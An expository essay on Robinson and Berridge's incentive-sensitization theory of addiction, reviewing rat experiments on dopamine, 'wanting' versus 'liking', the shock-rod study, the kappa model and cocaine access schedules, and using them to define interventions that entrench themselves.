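# Wanting versus liking in addiction, and what it shows about interventions that sustain themselves

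## Wanting, liking and interventions that sustain themselves

In drug addiction, taking a drug gains priority over activities that the person once valued more. Many people with an addiction enjoy the drug, but others keep seeking it even though they enjoy it very little. Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, describe users who say they are miserable, their lives are in ruins and the drug is not even that good any more, but who still want it. Someone in this position may spend a whole day raising money and finding a dealer for an injection whose effect soon passes. The strength of the desire often bewilders the person.

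Such cases matter for any hedonic intervention, meaning any deliberate change to how good a person feels, whether by drug, electrode, conversation (with a human being or a chatbot) or other means. If the change must stay reversible, the person has to be physically able to stop and also able to choose to stop when stopping would be better for them. An intervention that strengthens people's motivation to continue it, while their pleasure stays level or falls, weakens their ability to choose to stop, and to an observer they look like satisfied users.

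### "Wanting", "liking", desire and craving

Everyday English uses "want" for several processes, so researchers use quotation marks to distinguish them. "Wanting", also called incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or of its cue, which is a sight, place, person or message that has come to predict the reward. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, drives this pull, which can act on a person who has no conscious desire for the reward. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. Experimenters measure it in animals by facial reactions and in people mostly by ratings. Cognitive desire is wanting in the ordinary sense, a conscious wish for something one expects to be good. Craving is the felt urge. In 1993 Robinson and Berridge treated craving as very strong "wanting", but in later work they separate the two because "wanting" can steer behaviour without any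 felt urge.

All four are usually directed at the same thing. A hungry woman passes a bakery at lunchtime. The smell catches her attention and draws her in ("wanting"), she thinks a roll would be a good lunch (cognitive desire), she feels an urge to have it (craving), and she enjoys eating it ("liking"). Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, regards this as normal, with "wanting" adding urgency to a wish the person already has.

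Now suppose she shops for groceries before dinner, firmly intending to buy only what is on her list. She sees a display of cakes and puts one in her basket before she has felt anything she would call a craving. When she eats it after dinner, she finds it dull. Her cognitive desire was to stick to the list and her "liking" for the cake was slight, but seeing it still led her to take it, because hunger had magnified the cue's pull. Berridge points to a related effect in Walter Mischel's experiments on self-control, in which children could have one marshmallow at once or two if they waited a few minutes. Waiting was much harder with a marshmallow in view. Children who managed it often turned away or pretended the marshmallow was only a photograph.

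Laboratory studies of drug users show the gap between "wanting" and craving more clearly. Fischman and Foltin let cocaine users choose between a placebo and an intravenous dose of 4 milligrams. The users reported no effect from this dose, and the experimenters detected no change in heart or blood pressure. The users often insisted that they were sampling both options equally and that both were placebo, but the session records showed that they were choosing the cocaine. Lamb and colleagues found something similar with former heroin users, who worked for a low dose of morphine but not for a placebo, although four of the five could not tell the two apart.

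In both results, people's behaviour differed from what they could report. The results are weaker evidence that no pleasure reaction occurred, because Berridge himself argues that such reactions can happen outside awareness, where ratings cannot detect them. Ratings can also mislead because, as Robinson and Berridge warned in 1993, a person who notices no desire for something may wrongly conclude that they do not enjoy it. This difficulty affects any claim about "wanting" and "liking" in people, and is one reason the theory relies so heavily on animal research.

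### What repeated use changes

The mesolimbic dopamine system is a set of dopamine neurons that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain, and to related areas. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal. Robinson and Berridge gave up that view after rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still reacted to sugar with normal pleasure, though they no longer sought food.

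Cues trigger pulses of "wanting" that last for seconds or minutes, according to *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016). The strength of a pulse depends on what the person has learned about the cue and on the current state of their dopamine system. Stress, excitement, appetite and intoxication all strengthen the pulse, so a single dose can make the next one harder to refuse. Vividly imagining a cue can also trigger a pulse. Craving depends on the surroundings too. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight, when they cannot smoke, and begin to feel it as the plane nears its destination.

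Repeated exposure to a drug can alter this system in opposite directions at once. Tolerance is a weaker effect from the same dose, and withdrawal is the distress that follows when the dose stops. Sensitization is a lasting increase in the response to the drug or its cues. Berridge explains that tolerance and sensitization can develop in many of the same neurons, through parallel chains of molecular events. During heavy use, and for days or weeks afterwards, tolerance and withdrawal can hide the sensitization, which remains after they fade, sometimes for years. After detoxification, a person may therefore feel well and still react more strongly to drug cues than before the addiction began. This reaction is intermittent, because a sensitized system overreacts when a cue appears and need not be overactive the rest of the time.

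### The incentive-sensitization theory

Robinson and Berridge built their 1993 theory by joining what each had found: Robinson had studied sensitization, Berridge the separation of "wanting" from "liking". Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, reduce the argument to three premises:

1. Repeated, intermittent exposure to addictive drugs sensitizes the mesolimbic dopamine system in vulnerable individuals.
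2. Sensitization persists long after drug use ends.
3. Dopamine produces "wanting" for rewards, especially when a cue triggers it, and does not produce "liking".

In a susceptible person, cue-triggered "wanting" for a drug will therefore grow with repeated use and then persist, regardless of how the pleasure changes. Because the surges of dopamine coincide with the drug and the things around it, the person learns to associate the extra "wanting" with the syringe, the dealer's street or the act of injecting, and not with everything they meet.

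The theory's distinctive claim is that dopamine produces "wanting" but not pleasure. Sensitization would therefore make a user want the drug more, even though it feels no better than before. If dopamine produced pleasure, a sensitized user would enjoy each dose more and could get by on less of the drug, which does not match how people describe addiction.

Robinson and Berridge's theory requires only that the gap between "wanting" and "liking" widens, so it can fit a person who enjoys the drug as much as ever. People often misread it as saying that pleasure has to decline. Robinson and Berridge now accept some of the blame for this, because the graph in their 1993 paper showed pleasure sloping gently downward. They drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who believed that tolerance reduces drug pleasure, although they noted in the same paper that there was little objective evidence for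 this.

The theory applies to a minority of people who try drugs. According to figures cited by Robinson and Berridge, 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4 per cent of patients who take prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Pleasure, company or relief from anxiety may fully explain much of the other use. Restricting the theory to vulnerable people is realistic, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone who uses a drug heavily without becoming addicted can be classed afterwards as not vulnerable. Tests that measure sensitization directly, or that follow people over time, are therefore more useful.

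### Rival explanations

The oldest rival theory holds that people keep taking a drug to escape the distress of being without it. Its formal version, opponent-process theory, says that a drug first sets off a pleasant process, and the brain responds with an unpleasant one that restores the balance. With repetition, the unpleasant process grows stronger and lasts longer, which dulls the pleasure while the drug is acting and causes misery when it wears off. George Koob and colleagues have linked this growing distress to stress chemicals in and around the amygdala. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal, and add that withdrawal can itself strengthen "wanting", but they deny that withdrawal is the main problem. Withdrawal from cocaine can be modest and brief, people relapse months after any withdrawal has passed, and craving for cocaine is often highest immediately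 after a dose, when withdrawal should be at its weakest. One user corrected a doctor who had confused craving with withdrawal, explaining that craving means wanting the drug so badly you can almost taste it, without being sick. Defenders of the withdrawal account reply that sensitization may matter early in an addiction and count for less later on, so the dispute depends partly on how long sensitization lasts.

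Another explanation is habit, in which the drug user acts without much motivation of either kind. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie described eating an apple and recommending it to a visitor as a splendid way to avoid a smoke, when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had always smoked after finishing a meal, so he lit a cigarette after finishing the apple. Everitt and Robbins propose that drug taking progresses from voluntary to habitual to compulsive. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction*, a review that compares several models of addiction, describes how they tie this progression to a shift in brain activity from the lower (ventral) to the upper (dorsal) part of the striatum. Experimenters usually test for a habit by checking whether an action continues after its reward has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge object that excessive "wanting" could produce the same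 result. They also note that people with addictions must constantly improvise to find money and new suppliers under difficult conditions, which no fixed routine could do. This second objection seems stronger, though it bears more on how people obtain drugs than on how they consume them.

The final explanation is that self-control is weakened by a fault in the frontal cortex, which normally restrains impulses. The weakness may precede drug use or result from it. Robinson and Berridge have long accepted that it contributes, but they regard the urge itself as the primary problem, and they point out that giving in need not mean that control is poor. Someone who meets drug cues every day may resist many times and still relapse after a single failure. A general loss of restraint should affect responses to many temptations, whereas sensitized "wanting" should concentrate on one. In brain-imaging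 studies that Berridge cites, people with gambling or shopping addictions reacted more strongly to cues for their own addiction than to cues for other rewards. This supports sensitized "wanting", but only indirectly, because such imaging tracks blood oxygen and not dopamine itself.

Most of these objections come from Robinson and Berridge, who have their own theory to defend. The explanations also do not exclude one another, and one person could easily be subject to all of them. In a review, Meyer, King and Ferrario assign two forms of instrumental learning to one brain system, and cue-driven motivation and the relief of distress to another, with a further role for frontal cortical areas.

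### When an intervention entrenches itself

An intervention is self-entrenching if it raises the motivation to continue it by more than its benefit would explain. Persistence alone, even fierce persistence, is not a sign that anything has gone wrong, because the benefit may explain it. For example, a patient with chronic pain who would fight hard to keep an effective painkiller has a good reason to, and would in time lose interest in it if it stopped working.

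Fear of withdrawal is a separate reason to keep taking a drug. Some medicines cause withdrawal symptoms but have little appeal outside treatment. Robinson and Berridge give the older antidepressants imipramine and amitriptyline as examples. A patient may stay on such a drug only because stopping is painful. The next dose brings relief, even if the drug created the need for it, so the patient is motivated by a real benefit. This can trap a person quite effectively, but reducing the dose gradually can lessen the distress, and the reason to resume is gone once withdrawal is over.

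An intervention is self-entrenching when the motivation to continue it exceeds what its benefits and the pain of stopping can explain. Incentive sensitization would produce this result, and so would a habit that outlived its usefulness, so the definition does not presuppose that Robinson and Berridge are right. A person may still enjoy a self-entrenching intervention a good deal, but be drawn to it far more than the enjoyment warrants, and may still be able to stop. The same drug can help a patient, cause withdrawal and entrench itself, in proportions that differ between patients.

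Watching what people do is not enough to tell these apart. In their 1993 glossary, Robinson and Berridge use the term "sham reward" for activity in the "wanting" system without pleasure. They observe that the resulting behaviour looks the same as the pursuit of a real reward on every measure of "wanting". Only a measure that responds to pleasure can distinguish the two. Frequency of use, willingness to pay and distance travelled would therefore not show that an intervention is doing its users good, and simply asking them whether they want to continue might not either. The benefit has to be estimated separately and compared with the motivation. The timing of the comparison also matters. In the first weeks after stopping, withdrawal can make the motivation look greater than it will later be, while tolerance can hide a sensitized response to cues that has yet to emerge.

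## Rats that enjoy sugar without seeking it, and seek shocks without enjoying them

To test whether an animal enjoys a reward as much as it pursues it, experimenters need a measure of enjoyment that doesn't depend on pursuit. Robinson and Berridge relied on one that works for tastes. Researchers using it have found that some rats enjoy sugar but never seek it, and that others seek it harder without enjoying it more. Most of the case for separating "wanting" from "liking" began with those findings.

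### Counting licks and gapes

In the taste reactivity test, an experimenter infuses a little solution into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so the rat does not have to do anything to get it. Observers then watch film of the rat's face in slow motion and count particular movements. After sugar, a rat licks its lips and paws and sticks its tongue out rhythmically, which observers score as "liking". After something bitter, it gapes, shakes its head and wipes its face, which they score as disgust.

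Robinson and Berridge compare the method to how a parent judges whether a baby enjoys its food. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. This resemblance alone is weak evidence that the faces show pleasure, because related species could also share an automatic reflex to sugar. The fact that the same taste can produce opposite faces is stronger evidence. A rat that has learned to associate a sweet taste with illness gapes at it, and a rat short of sodium licks its lips at salt water it would normally reject. The faces depend on how much the animal values the taste at that moment, as a measure of pleasure should.

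### Taking dopamine away

Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change rats' "liking" reactions to sugar. On the older view of dopamine as the pleasure signal, they should have reduced those reactions and perhaps increased disgust. Since a drug may leave some dopamine signalling intact, the researchers also injected rats' brains with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, in experiments first published in 1989. Some rats lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum.

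These rats never ate or drank on their own and pursued no other reward. But when sugar solution reached their mouths through the tube, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did.

Two further tests make it less likely that the licking was an empty reflex that carried on after the pleasure had gone. The experimenters taught rats without dopamine to associate a sweet taste with illness, and the rats then gaped and shook their heads at a taste they had previously "liked". They also gave rats without dopamine a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine, and the rats' "liking" reactions to a different sweet taste increased. The reactions could therefore still change in either direction, and "liking" could increase in animals that never sought food.

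The rats' failure to eat is harder to interpret because losing dopamine also impairs movement, as it does in Parkinson's disease. A rat that cannot start moving towards its dish will starve however much it wants the food. The lesions are therefore strong evidence that "liking" for sugar does not need dopamine, but weaker evidence that the rats had lost motivation. Raising dopamine in rats that can move normally avoids this problem.

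### Adding dopamine

Robinson and Berridge report that stimulating the mesolimbic dopamine system made rats pursue or eat more food but did not increase their "liking" reactions to it, as it should have if dopamine produced pleasure. In one such experiment, published in 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge used rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar and, separately, that a cue announced free sugar. They injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, directly into the accumbens. This greatly increased the rats' pressing while the cue was present. Pressing earned nothing during the test, so the rats could not have been responding to a better taste. In a separate test, amphetamine did not change their facial reactions to sugar.

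The lesions removed pursuit and the stimulation increased it, but neither changed "liking". Either result could have its own special explanation, but anyone who holds that dopamine causes pleasure has to explain away both. Still, the rats in the amphetamine experiment were seeking something they enjoyed, so one might still suspect that pursuit needs at least some pleasure to start from.

### The shock rod

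Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tried to make rats attracted to something painful. They used optogenetics to stimulate the central amygdala, a region that is involved in both fear and appetite and can activate the mesolimbic system. A virus carried the gene for a light-sensitive protein into neurons there, and laser light from an implanted fibre then made those neurons fire. Control rats received a virus without that gene, so the laser did not make their neurons fire.

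A metal rod about nine centimetres long, wrapped in electrified wire, stuck out from the wall of the test chamber. The laser came on whenever a rat moved within two centimetres of the rod, and touching the rod gave a shock. Control rats touched it once or twice, then stayed as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding towards it, as rats do to defend themselves against a threat. The stimulated rats kept coming back, taking an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. Between shocks they hovered over the rod and sniffed it, and each day at least two-thirds of them nibbled or chewed it, shocking their mouths and tongues. Rats often nibble a metal lever that predicts food, so the chewing suggests they were treating the rod like a cue for a reward.

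The experimenters then placed an opaque block across the chamber, so that a rat could not easily see the rod and had to climb over the block to reach it. All five of the stimulated rats they tested did so. Each time a rat touched the rod, the experimenters put the rat back on the other side, and it climbed over again, about five times in a 15-minute session. Control rats crossed once or not at all. In a different chamber with no rod, stimulated rats also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod. They worked much less for a sound they knew from their home cage.

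The experiment would not separate "wanting" from "liking" if the laser had made the shock painless. Warlow and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that it still hurt:

- The stimulated rats flinched at each shock, just as the control rats did.
- On a day when the laser stayed off, they nearly stopped chewing after the first shock, and seven of eight cut their approaches and touches to less than half. They also began to kick bedding towards the rod.
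- When the experimenters paired the same stimulation with a tone that announced an unavoidable foot shock, rats froze for longer at the tone. A painkiller should have had the opposite effect.

A flinch could be a reflex, so the other two observations are stronger evidence. Warlow and colleagues accept that the laser may have partly numbed the mouths of a few rats that chewed the most. They call the result perhaps the strongest demonstration so far that "wanting" can arise in the "complete absence" of "liking". This slightly overstates the evidence. The shocks seem to have stayed unpleasant, but nobody measured whether the rats took any pleasure in approaching and sniffing the rod. An earlier study found that this stimulation did not increase "liking" reactions to sugar, which makes such pleasure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

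The rats do not seem to have put up with the shocks just because they enjoyed the laser. When Warlow and colleagues offered rats the laser alone, only seven of 29 worked for it reliably. *Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which about 60 per cent did, which makes enjoyment harder to rule out as the explanation. But the rats that would not work for the laser still went to the rod. Among those in which the laser activated all types of neuron in the region, they touched it about 14 times a session, compared with 17 for the rats that did work for the laser. The difference was not statistically significant, although with so few rats the test could easily have missed a real one. Stronger evidence is that any rat could have had the laser without the shock by staying close to the rod and not touching it, and none did.

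Both teams also tried a dummy rod that looked almost the same and triggered the laser but gave no shock, and the rats showed no special interest in it. The shock therefore seems to have made the rod more attractive. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the stimulation strengthens the pull of things that already activate the motivational system, whether pleasant or unpleasant, and has little effect on neutral objects. They also doubt that the rats wanted the shock itself, because some briefly held a paw back from the rod, as if to avoid being hurt, before their fascination drew them too close. On this reading, the rats "wanted" the rod, and the shocks were the result of getting it.

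Nguyen and Berridge also found that stimulating only neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor was enough to attract rats to the shocks. These rats took more than 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than two for control rats. The stimulated rats took about two on a day without the laser and between 11 and 12 when it returned the next day. Stimulating neurons that carry the D2 receptor, or neurons that release a stress chemical called CRF, produced no attraction, though the D2 group had only four rats. The D1 result strengthens the link between dopamine and the attraction, but only indirectly, because the laser made these neurons fire without dopamine having to act on them.

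The rats were attracted to the rod on the first day, when they had no habit of touching it and no withdrawal to relieve, so an animal can pursue something that harms it without either. The stimulation could also narrow an animal's interests. When rats were offered both sugar and cocaine, about 87 per cent of their choices went to the reward paired with the laser, whether that was sugar or cocaine. Control rats split their choices about evenly.

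These rats show that the motivation to continue can far exceed any benefit. But the experimenters supplied the extra motivation with a laser, and most of it disappeared when they switched the laser off, so the rats do not show how an intervention could produce it by itself. For an intervention to entrench itself, its own use would have to change the brain in this way, as addictive drugs do through sensitization, according to the theory.

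### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

The body's ordinary needs can also change how strongly a cue attracts an animal. In 2013 Mike Robinson (not the Terry Robinson who co-wrote the theory) and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of one metal lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and that a second lever meant sugar. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made them lose sodium, which gave them an appetite for salt they had never had before. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

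This is a problem for the theory that a cue's attraction is only a stored record of the rewards that followed it. In a common mathematical version of the theory, temporal-difference learning, an animal estimates the reward that a cue predicts and corrects the estimate whenever the outcome is better or worse than expected. The rats' estimate for the salt lever was negative, and they had experienced no new outcome that could correct it, so something other than new learning had made the lever attract them instead of repelling them.

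*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that looked for the same reversal in the brain. Rats learned that one tone predicted water three times as salty as the sea, another predicted sugar and a third predicted nothing. The experimenters recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the accumbens. At first only the sugar tone made these neurons fire strongly. After a night of sodium loss, and before the rats had tasted salt again, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone. The responses to the other two tones did not increase, so the rats had not simply become more excitable.

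These salt experiments show that "wanting" can change before the rat has experienced any pleasure from the salt. "Wanting" and "liking" still end up matching, because a rat short of sodium also "likes" salt when it gets some. The change in "wanting" helps the rat, since it needs the salt. A drug that acts on the same system could make a cue trigger more "wanting" when the body needs nothing.

It is uncertain how far salt appetite depends on dopamine. In one experiment in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens changed the animals' water intake but not their salt appetite. Shutting down the whole accumbens did reduce their motivation for salt. The same research found that dopamine neurons respond differently to salt when the body is short of sodium, so dopamine may still play a part elsewhere in the brain. But the salt experiments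 alone cannot establish that dopamine produces every kind of "wanting".

### The kappa model

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into an equation. They keep the learned value of a cue but let the current state of the body and brain change its effect on motivation:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tilde V(s_t)$ is the incentive salience of the present cue, $r_t$ is the reward the animal has learned to associate directly with it, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the learned value of whatever comes next. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The positive number $\kappa$ (kappa) represents the state of the body and brain. If that state is the same as during learning, $\kappa$ equals 1 and the equation gives the ordinary learned value. Hunger, intoxication or sensitization can raise $\kappa$ above 1, and being full can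 lower it below 1.

The model has two versions of the term that contains $\kappa$:

$$\tilde r = \kappa r_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde r = r_t + \log \kappa$$

Zhang and colleagues use the first when a cue becomes more or less attractive, and the second when it switches between attractive and repulsive.

In the simulation, a cue for sugar gains value over ten learning steps and reaches about 1.25. Suppose the sugar comes with the cue and nothing follows it, so the last term of the equation is zero. A change in $\kappa$ then changes the pull of the cue without changing the rat's memory of the sugar. If a change of state raises $\kappa$ to 5, the pull rises to 5 × 1.25 = 6.25. If the rat has eaten its fill and $\kappa$ falls to 0.2, the pull drops to 0.25.

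A cue for very salty water starts with a value of −1.25. Multiplying this by 5 would give −6.25, so a rat that badly needed salt would avoid the cue even more. The second version, using natural logarithms, gives −1.25 + ln 5 = 0.36, and the cue becomes mildly attractive. With a weaker appetite (for example, $\kappa$ = 2), the total is −0.56 and the rat still avoids the cue.

Zhang and colleagues considered letting $\kappa$ become negative, which would also reverse a cue's value. But this would reverse the ranking of a whole group of tastes, making the animal's favorite the one it disliked most. They argue that in actual reversals the favorite often becomes the one disliked least, and adding the same amount to every value preserves that order.

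Choosing a formula to suit the outcome is still unsatisfactory. Multiplication alone could produce the reversal if several features of salt water had separate values. Suppose the sodium is worth +0.25 to the rat and the harsh taste −1.5, so the total is again −1.25. If sodium loss multiplies only the sodium's value, by 8, the total becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplication might account for the neural responses they recorded to the salt tone, because a neuron's firing rate can rise from low to high but cannot go below zero.

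The model makes a sharper prediction when two cues precede the reward in sequence. Suppose the sugar is worth 1 and counts as arriving with the second cue, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. Normally, the first cue is worth 0.8 and the second is worth 1. If a drug raises $\kappa$ to 3, the second cue's value rises to 3, but the first cue's value stays at 0.8, because no reward comes directly with it and $\kappa$ does not change the learned value of what comes next. The drug should therefore strengthen the cue closest to the reward, even though the first cue is the earliest signal that sugar is coming.

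Zhang and colleagues report this pattern in the ventral pallidum. After amphetamine, and in rats sensitized by earlier doses, neurons fired more to the second cue. Their responses to the first cue and to the sugar itself, the moment of greatest "liking", did not grow in the same way. This supports the model better than the salt example does, because the model predicts which of several responses will grow. But $\kappa$ has no measure independent of the changes it is supposed to explain, so the numbers illustrate the theory and cannot forecast how strongly a particular rat will respond. Zhang and colleagues also give each appetite its own $\kappa$ while allowing that one may spill over into another, as when some people addicted to cocaine also show heightened sexual motivation. This flexibility means the model could fit many different results.

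The model's main use is to show how someone could be strongly drawn to a thing they do not expect to enjoy. Zhang and colleagues separate three values: how good a reward is when it arrives, how good the person predicts it will be, and how strongly its cue moves them to choose it. A change in $\kappa$ affects only the last. A person with a high $\kappa$ for a drug could correctly expect little pleasure from it and still reach for it when the cue appeared, so trying to correct their expectations would not help much.

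### Do the faces measure pleasure?

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling and that people's reports of their feelings are the only reliable evidence for it. On his view, a rat may react to sugar without feeling anything. Berridge answers that nobody can be certain of another person's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. This is a good defence of studying pleasure in animals, but it does not establish that a rat consciously enjoys the sugar. Berridge does not need it to, because "liking" in his sense can occur without awareness. But conscious feeling is what matters for an intervention meant to improve how people feel, and the rats' facial expressions are only indirect evidence of it.

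Another objection is anatomical, because rats still lick at sugar and gape at bitter tastes after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the forebrain. The basic movements therefore do not require the parts of the brain that researchers usually associate with pleasure. In an intact rat, though, drugs that act on certain forebrain sites change how often the movements occur, which suggests that the forebrain normally adjusts them. In practice, the test is also limited to things a rat can taste. Rats do not lick their lips when cocaine enters through a vein, so researchers who say that dopamine does not produce drug pleasure in rats are extending a result about sugar to something the test cannot measure.

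Rolls (2025) ties motivation and pleasure more closely together in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. Motivation is the state of acting to obtain an expected reward, and emotion is the state that follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. The same genes and brain systems define the rewards for both. This account fits most behaviour, in which animals work for what they enjoy. But it also makes the shock rod a reward, because rats climbed a barrier to reach it, even though they flinched when they touched it. The definition can accommodate such a case only if researchers measure the animal's reaction separately from its work, as Berridge does. Rolls also observes that damage to the amygdala hardly changes most emotional behaviour and feelings in people. Since the shock-rod result began with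 stimulation of the amygdala, this is a reason for caution in applying it to humans.

Opioids complicate the separation further because their effects depend on where they act. Susana Peciña and Berridge injected tiny amounts of an opioid drug at different points in the shell, or outer part, of the accumbens. At one site near the front, about a cubic millimetre in size, the drug made rats lick their lips more at sugar and eat more. At other sites in the shell, it made them eat more without increasing "liking". Researchers call a site like the first a hedonic hotspot, and Warlow and colleagues mention others in the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula.

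"Wanting" and "liking" can therefore change separately under some conditions and increase together under others. When an opioid acts on a hotspot, rats may eat more because the food tastes better. In that case the benefit explains the added motivation, and the opioid is not entrenching itself. The opioid may also increase "wanting" directly, as it seems to do elsewhere in the shell. Heroin reaches all of these sites, so a person who takes it may get more pleasure and also more motivation than the pleasure explains.

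Warlow and colleagues also examined the brains of the rats attracted to the shock rod for Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. They found raised levels in the front part of the accumbens shell, the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula, in areas that contain hotspots. They interpret this as a sign that the rod had engaged circuits that normally attract rats to rewards. But the same areas can also increase "liking", and Fos levels can't be used to tell which of the two the neurons were producing. The evidence that these rats did not enjoy the shocks comes from their behaviour, mainly how quickly they turned against the rod when the laser was off.

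## Cocaine taken in bursts: how wanting grows and lasts

In the shock-rod experiment, a laser supplied the rats' extra motivation. According to the incentive-sensitization theory, an addictive drug supplies it through its own use, in a loop:

1. A dose raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Cocaine does this by blocking the transporters that normally clear dopamine away. Other drugs take other routes, which *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction* describes: nicotine excites dopamine neurons directly, while alcohol and opioids quieten the cells that hold those neurons back.
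2. Repeated doses sensitize the system.
3. The sights and sounds that accompany the drug gain a stronger pull.
4. When one of these cues appears, it triggers "wanting", and the animal or person takes another dose.

Pleasure plays no part in these steps. The loop can break, for example when the drug is unavailable or the person resists the urge.

Researchers first saw sensitization in the way rats move. *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction* (Robinson and Berridge, 2000) shows results from rats that had lost the dopamine neurons on one side of the brain. Amphetamine makes such rats turn in circles, so the number of turns measures the drug's effect. The rats received the same dose ten times, three or four days apart, and turned more as the sessions went on. The experimenters then gave half that dose to these rats and to others that had previously received only saline, and the rats with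 a history of amphetamine turned more. With many drugs, sensitization typically appears only when the doses are intermittent, and it is strongest when they are far apart.

To study motivation, researchers let rats give themselves cocaine and measure how hard the rats will work for it. They can't infer motivation from movement alone, because a rat may move more without wanting the drug more.

### Short, long and intermittent access

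A rat with a tube in a vein presses a lever, or pokes its nose into a hole, to receive a small dose of cocaine. A light or tone usually accompanies the dose and becomes a cue. Short access lasts one to three hours a day and long access at least six, according to *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*. On intermittent access, a rat can take cocaine for five minutes and then has to wait 25 minutes before it can take more. The rats in *Dissociation Between Incubation of Cocaine Craving and Anxiety-Related Behaviors* had twelve of these five-minute periods in a six-hour session, or one hour of access in total.

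A rat with long access to cocaine takes several doses quickly at the start of the session, then just enough to keep the level in its brain high and fairly steady. With intermittent access, the level repeatedly rises sharply and then falls.

Experimenters measure effort in two main ways. In a progressive-ratio test, each dose requires more presses than the last, and the breakpoint is where the rat gives up. In a demand test, the experimenter raises the number of presses required per milligram and records how much cocaine the rat still takes. Suppose two rats each take 1 milligram when a milligram requires ten presses. When it requires 100, one rat cuts its intake to 0.2 milligrams and the other to 0.8, so the first makes 20 presses and the second makes 80. The test therefore separates how much cocaine an animal prefers from how hard it will work to get it.

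Kawa (2018), in *The Importance of the Temporal Pattern of Drug Use in Addiction*, and Robinson and Berridge report broadly this pattern:

| Schedule | Cocaine taken | Effect on dopamine | Effort for cocaine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short access | Modest and usually stable | Some sensitization, but less than after intermittent access | Lower than after intermittent access |
| Long access | The most, and rising over the sessions | Weaker response at first, stronger about a month after stopping | Higher than after short access in some experiments but not others; the increase can fade within days |
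| Intermittent access | Much less than on long access, but also rising | Stronger response, which grows after stopping | The highest; the increase lasts at least 50 days after stopping |

Zimmer and colleagues (2012) ran one of the few experiments that directly compared all three schedules. After 14 sessions, the rats on intermittent access were more motivated to seek cocaine than those on long access. In *Less is more*, Kawa, Bentzley and Robinson (2016) gave rats cocaine over about 70 days, mostly on the intermittent schedule, and found that they became steadily more willing to work for it. After a period without cocaine, a dose or a cue also brought back strong drug seeking.

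Most of the dopamine results come from Sara Jones's laboratory, which examined slices of the accumbens. Cocaine blocked the dopamine transporters less effectively after long access, and more effectively after intermittent access, than in rats that had never had the drug. Slices cannot show what happens while an animal takes cocaine, so Kawa sampled dopamine in the brains of awake rats as they took it. Intermittent access had raised their motivation, and the rats with the strongest motivation tended to have the largest dopamine response. The theory predicts this, but a correlation cannot establish that the larger response caused the motivation.

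In Kawa's demand tests, over 30 intermittent sessions, rats cut back less and less when cocaine took more effort to get, but the amount they preferred when it took little effort stayed the same. How hard a rat would work for cocaine didn't depend on how much it had been taking. In their daily sessions, the rats took more as the weeks passed, and all of the increase came in the first minute of each five-minute period. They seem to have become more eager for cocaine without needing a larger amount to satisfy them.

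### Speed and uncertainty

Intermittent access changes several things at once, so comparing whole schedules doesn't show which change matters most. The breaks may prevent the brain from adapting to the drug. Robinson and Berridge note that neurons exposed to high levels of dopamine may reduce their number of D2 receptors, which partly compensates for the excess. A rat whose cocaine level repeatedly falls may compensate less and so remain responsive to each burst. The rat may also get more chances to learn about cues, because the lever reappears at the start of every burst.

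*Sugar addiction* reviews separate experiments on the speed of delivery, in which rats reached higher breakpoints when cocaine entered the vein over five seconds than over 25 or 50. A fast rise in the drug level seems to strengthen motivation even without long breaks between doses. This may partly explain why smoked or injected drugs are often more addictive than swallowed ones.

Uncertainty can strengthen a cue even without a drug. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which rats were more attracted to a cue that led to a reward half the time than to one that always did, although the uncertain cue predicted only half as much reward on average. Rats that had experienced unpredictable rewards also responded more strongly to amphetamine later and took more of it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that this could help explain gambling, where wins are unpredictable. If they are right, an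 activity could sensitize people through the timing of its rewards alone, but most of this evidence comes from animals.

### What happens after the last dose

Tolerance can hide sensitization for a while after heavy use, so test results depend on when the rat is tested. A rat may respond weakly to cocaine in the first days after long access and strongly a few weeks later. After intermittent access, there is less tolerance to hide the sensitization. Kawa's rats were willing to work harder for cocaine after two weeks without it than at the end of their sessions.

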